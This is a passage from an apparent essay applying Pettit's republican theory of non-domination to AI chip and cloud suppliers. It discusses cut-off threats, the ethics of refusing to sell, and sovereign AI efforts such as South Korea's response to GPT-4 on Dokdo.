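The best-known argument against suppliers having this power comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not they ever do.

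The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave still isn't free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a colony whose imperial rulers mostly ignore it. After independence, the new government may pass more laws than the old one, yet most people would say the country had become freer.

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends this argument to relations between countries. A foreign government or multinational company can dominate a people by having the power to remove or penalise one of its options. For example, a company might threaten to move its factories elsewhere unless the government cuts its taxes. A cloud supplier could likewise threaten to withdraw its servers if schools teach pupils about contraception.

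For this, the supplier only needs to be able to make an answer from the tutor expensive, not to write the answer itself. The objection therefore doesn't depend on chips carrying values or on the supplier knowing how to train a model.

It also doesn't depend on the supplier making a threat. Suppose an American cloud company has never commented on the tutor, but the ministry removes a lesson on contraception in case somebody in Washington objects. The supplier has then affected what children learn, and a researcher looking for a demand would find none. Now suppose the ministry isn't worried and teaches whatever it likes. In Pettit's view it still isn't free, because it can do so only as long as the supplier is willing. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), a later statement of his theory, applies this even when whoever allows the freedom is benevolent, because being subject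 to anyone's will is enough to make a person unfree.

Pettit thinks the domination of a state is bad because of what it does to citizens, not bad in itself. If outsiders can penalise a government's decisions, its voters don't fully control it. For example, Kenyan parents could win an election on sex education and then find that their government was afraid to keep its promise.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that what matters is how secure people are from interference. They might say that customers lose very little freedom if their supplier is almost certain never to interfere. Pettit answers that people are still subject to a master even if he is reliably kind. Both sides have some reason to worry about chips, because interference is not a remote possibility. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models showed how suddenly the American government can act.

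The argument doesn't apply to every business that can refuse a customer. A baker, for example, doesn't dominate a town that has other bakers. The supplier's power depends on how badly the customer needs it and whether the customer can harm it in return. Anthropic can hurt Amazon by taking its business elsewhere, but a ministry that rents a few servers can't. If the ministry owned its machines and used an open-weight model, it might have several years to find another supplier.

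### Making suppliers less powerful

A promise never to interfere would not solve the problem, because the supplier could break it. The remedy is to reduce the supplier's power or the customer's dependence. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's theory to technology companies and repeats his three suggestions, which are to protect the weaker party, regulate the stronger one, and give the weaker one resources of its own. For the Kenyan tutor, these might mean:

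- a contract with a year's notice before any cut-off, and the right to take the weights and data elsewhere
- published rules that forbid a supplier to withdraw service over lawful teaching, and an independent court to enforce them
- enough machines, engineers and alternative suppliers to keep the tutor running after a dispute

Republican philosophers disagree about how much control over power is needed to stop it being arbitrary. Some think public and reliable rules are enough. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies meets this standard fairly well because it has a published numerical threshold, although the government that wrote the rule can also rewrite it. Others think the people affected must share control of the power, and Chinese companies and Kenyan parents have no say in American export rules.

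An advisory role would not give them one. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes consultation from processes whose results are binding, and a supplier could ignore a panel of Kenyan teachers it had only consulted. Even a binding right of appeal might not help. In a discussion of how humans could oversee superintelligent AI, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal power to overrule someone is not enough if nobody is able to use it. If an appeal took two years and the tutor was offline throughout, the ministry would probably give in.

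Hamilton thinks national governments are too weak to control multinational companies and calls for institutions that cross borders, such as the European Union. For this to work with chips, the American government would have to accept a court that could overrule its export decisions, which seems unlikely. Customers may have to rely more on their own resources.

Pettit suggests a simple test of whether they have enough. Representatives of free peoples can speak plainly to one another, without "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Kenya's education minister would pass this test if she could tell the supplier that the lesson was staying without worrying about losing access to the servers.

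### Selling chips to a developer that censors

DeepSeek built R1 with Nvidia's chips. Whether Nvidia shares the blame for the censorship in R1 depends on how much Nvidia contributed and what it could have known.

Hamilton discusses two cases in which technology companies were much more closely involved than Nvidia was with R1. Myanmar's military used Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook had to decide whether to block the posts. X agreed to censor some content at the request of Turkey's leaders before an election. Both companies controlled their own services and could decide what to do about particular posts. Nvidia sold a general-purpose processor and had no control over R1's answers, so it bears much less responsibility.

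The supplier could hardly claim that it didn't expect any censorship from a Chinese chatbot company, because China's rules for chatbots are public. It also couldn't easily argue that another company would have sold the chips, since it had few serious competitors. Its best defence is that the chips contributed equally to everything the model does, including translation and mathematics. Censorship also takes very little compute, so refusing to sell would have done more to prevent the model from being built than to prevent the censorship.

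A seller would deserve much more blame if it sent engineers to help build the censorship. A cloud company also has a continuing responsibility that a chip seller lacks, because it can stop helping. Microsoft could withdraw its services from the Israeli military unit, whereas Nvidia can't recall a chip after selling it.

### Refusing to sell

A company that refuses to supply chips to a developer that censors its model may want no part in the censorship. If it offers the chips on condition that the developer changes the model, it is trying to change the model's values. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the company would still refuse if it knew refusing would make no difference.

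Good motives don't remove the worry about domination. A buyer refused by one of twenty suppliers can go to another, but if the only supplier refuses, or a government forbids every supplier to sell, the buyer has nowhere else to go, whatever the reason for the refusal or ban. Cutting off an existing customer is usually worse than never selling to it, because the customer may have given up other options by then. A ban might still be justified, for example to protect people whom the buyer would otherwise harm, but its defenders can't say that they are only declining to help.

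An ordinary shortage is different because nobody has set out to limit anyone's choices. If a Kenyan university can't get chips because Microsoft and Google have bought them all, this would not count as interference on Pettit's view, quoted by Hamilton, that interference has to be more or less intentional. It may still be unfair, because people who didn't know whether they would be born in Nairobi or Seattle might well want a more equal distribution of chips.

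### Sovereign AI as a remedy

Many governments hope to escape this dependence by building "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country can produce with its own infrastructure, data and workers. Yew and colleagues report that South Korea's efforts were partly a response to GPT-4, which described the ownership of Dokdo as disputed between South Korea and Japan. South Korea governs these small islands and does not accept that there is a dispute.

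A national model could correct a foreign bias or introduce a domestic one, and the Dokdo dispute shows how hard it can be to tell which. Japan does claim the islands, so GPT-4's answer was accurate. A Korean model could argue that Korea has the better claim and still meet Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard, but it would fail that standard if it denied that Japan disagrees.

Chip makers also sell sovereign AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said "every country needs sovereign AI", and the company is working with more than ten governments to build it. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" clouds that keep European data in Europe, although both companies remain subject to American law. At a summit in 2025, France's digital minister called this kind of arrangement "sovereignty-washing".

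Yew and colleagues compare these offers with the oil industry. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership, but many couldn't inspect the companies' operations closely enough to control them. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because oil companies bought a resource from countries while Nvidia sells them one. A country that owns its chips can also keep using them after the seller has left. But it may still need the seller's software and replacement parts, and it may need engineers who know another system if it wants to switch. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, who may find it easiest to keep using its products.

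Many countries in the Compute Desert could not afford to do all this alone. In a guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, Singapore and Rwanda recommend that members pool their demand and expertise. A shared data centre would make each member less dependent on a foreign supplier, though more dependent on the other members.

A government that gains control of AI may also use it against its own citizens. Yew and colleagues trace the idea of "internet sovereignty" to a Chinese government paper of 2010, and cite a warning that governments often use such language to hide a wish for more control. Sovereignty can also belong to groups within a country. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed the right, against the federal government, to own and control data about themselves. A Kenyan national tutor could impose the majority's view of marriage on Muslim pupils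 near the Somali border, who might find that tutor no easier to change than an American one.

Pettit thinks that a people is free only if it controls its own state, so he gives a claim against outside domination only to states that represent their people. By his standard, a supplier might do some good by making a dictatorship's chatbot discuss torture in the country's prisons. Gädeke (2016) disagrees in *The Domination of States*, arguing that outsiders who dominate an oppressive state also dominate its people, who lose some of their power to decide how to govern themselves. She argues that any benefits to individuals don't make up for this loss.

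Gädeke's objection is persuasive where the supplier keeps the power to decide what the chatbot says. Citizens would get better answers, but they would be subject to the supplier's power as well as their government's, and the supplier could make the answers worse again whenever its interests changed. Outsiders who want to help could instead publish open-weight models that run on a laptop, which people could use and alter without permission from the supplier or their government.
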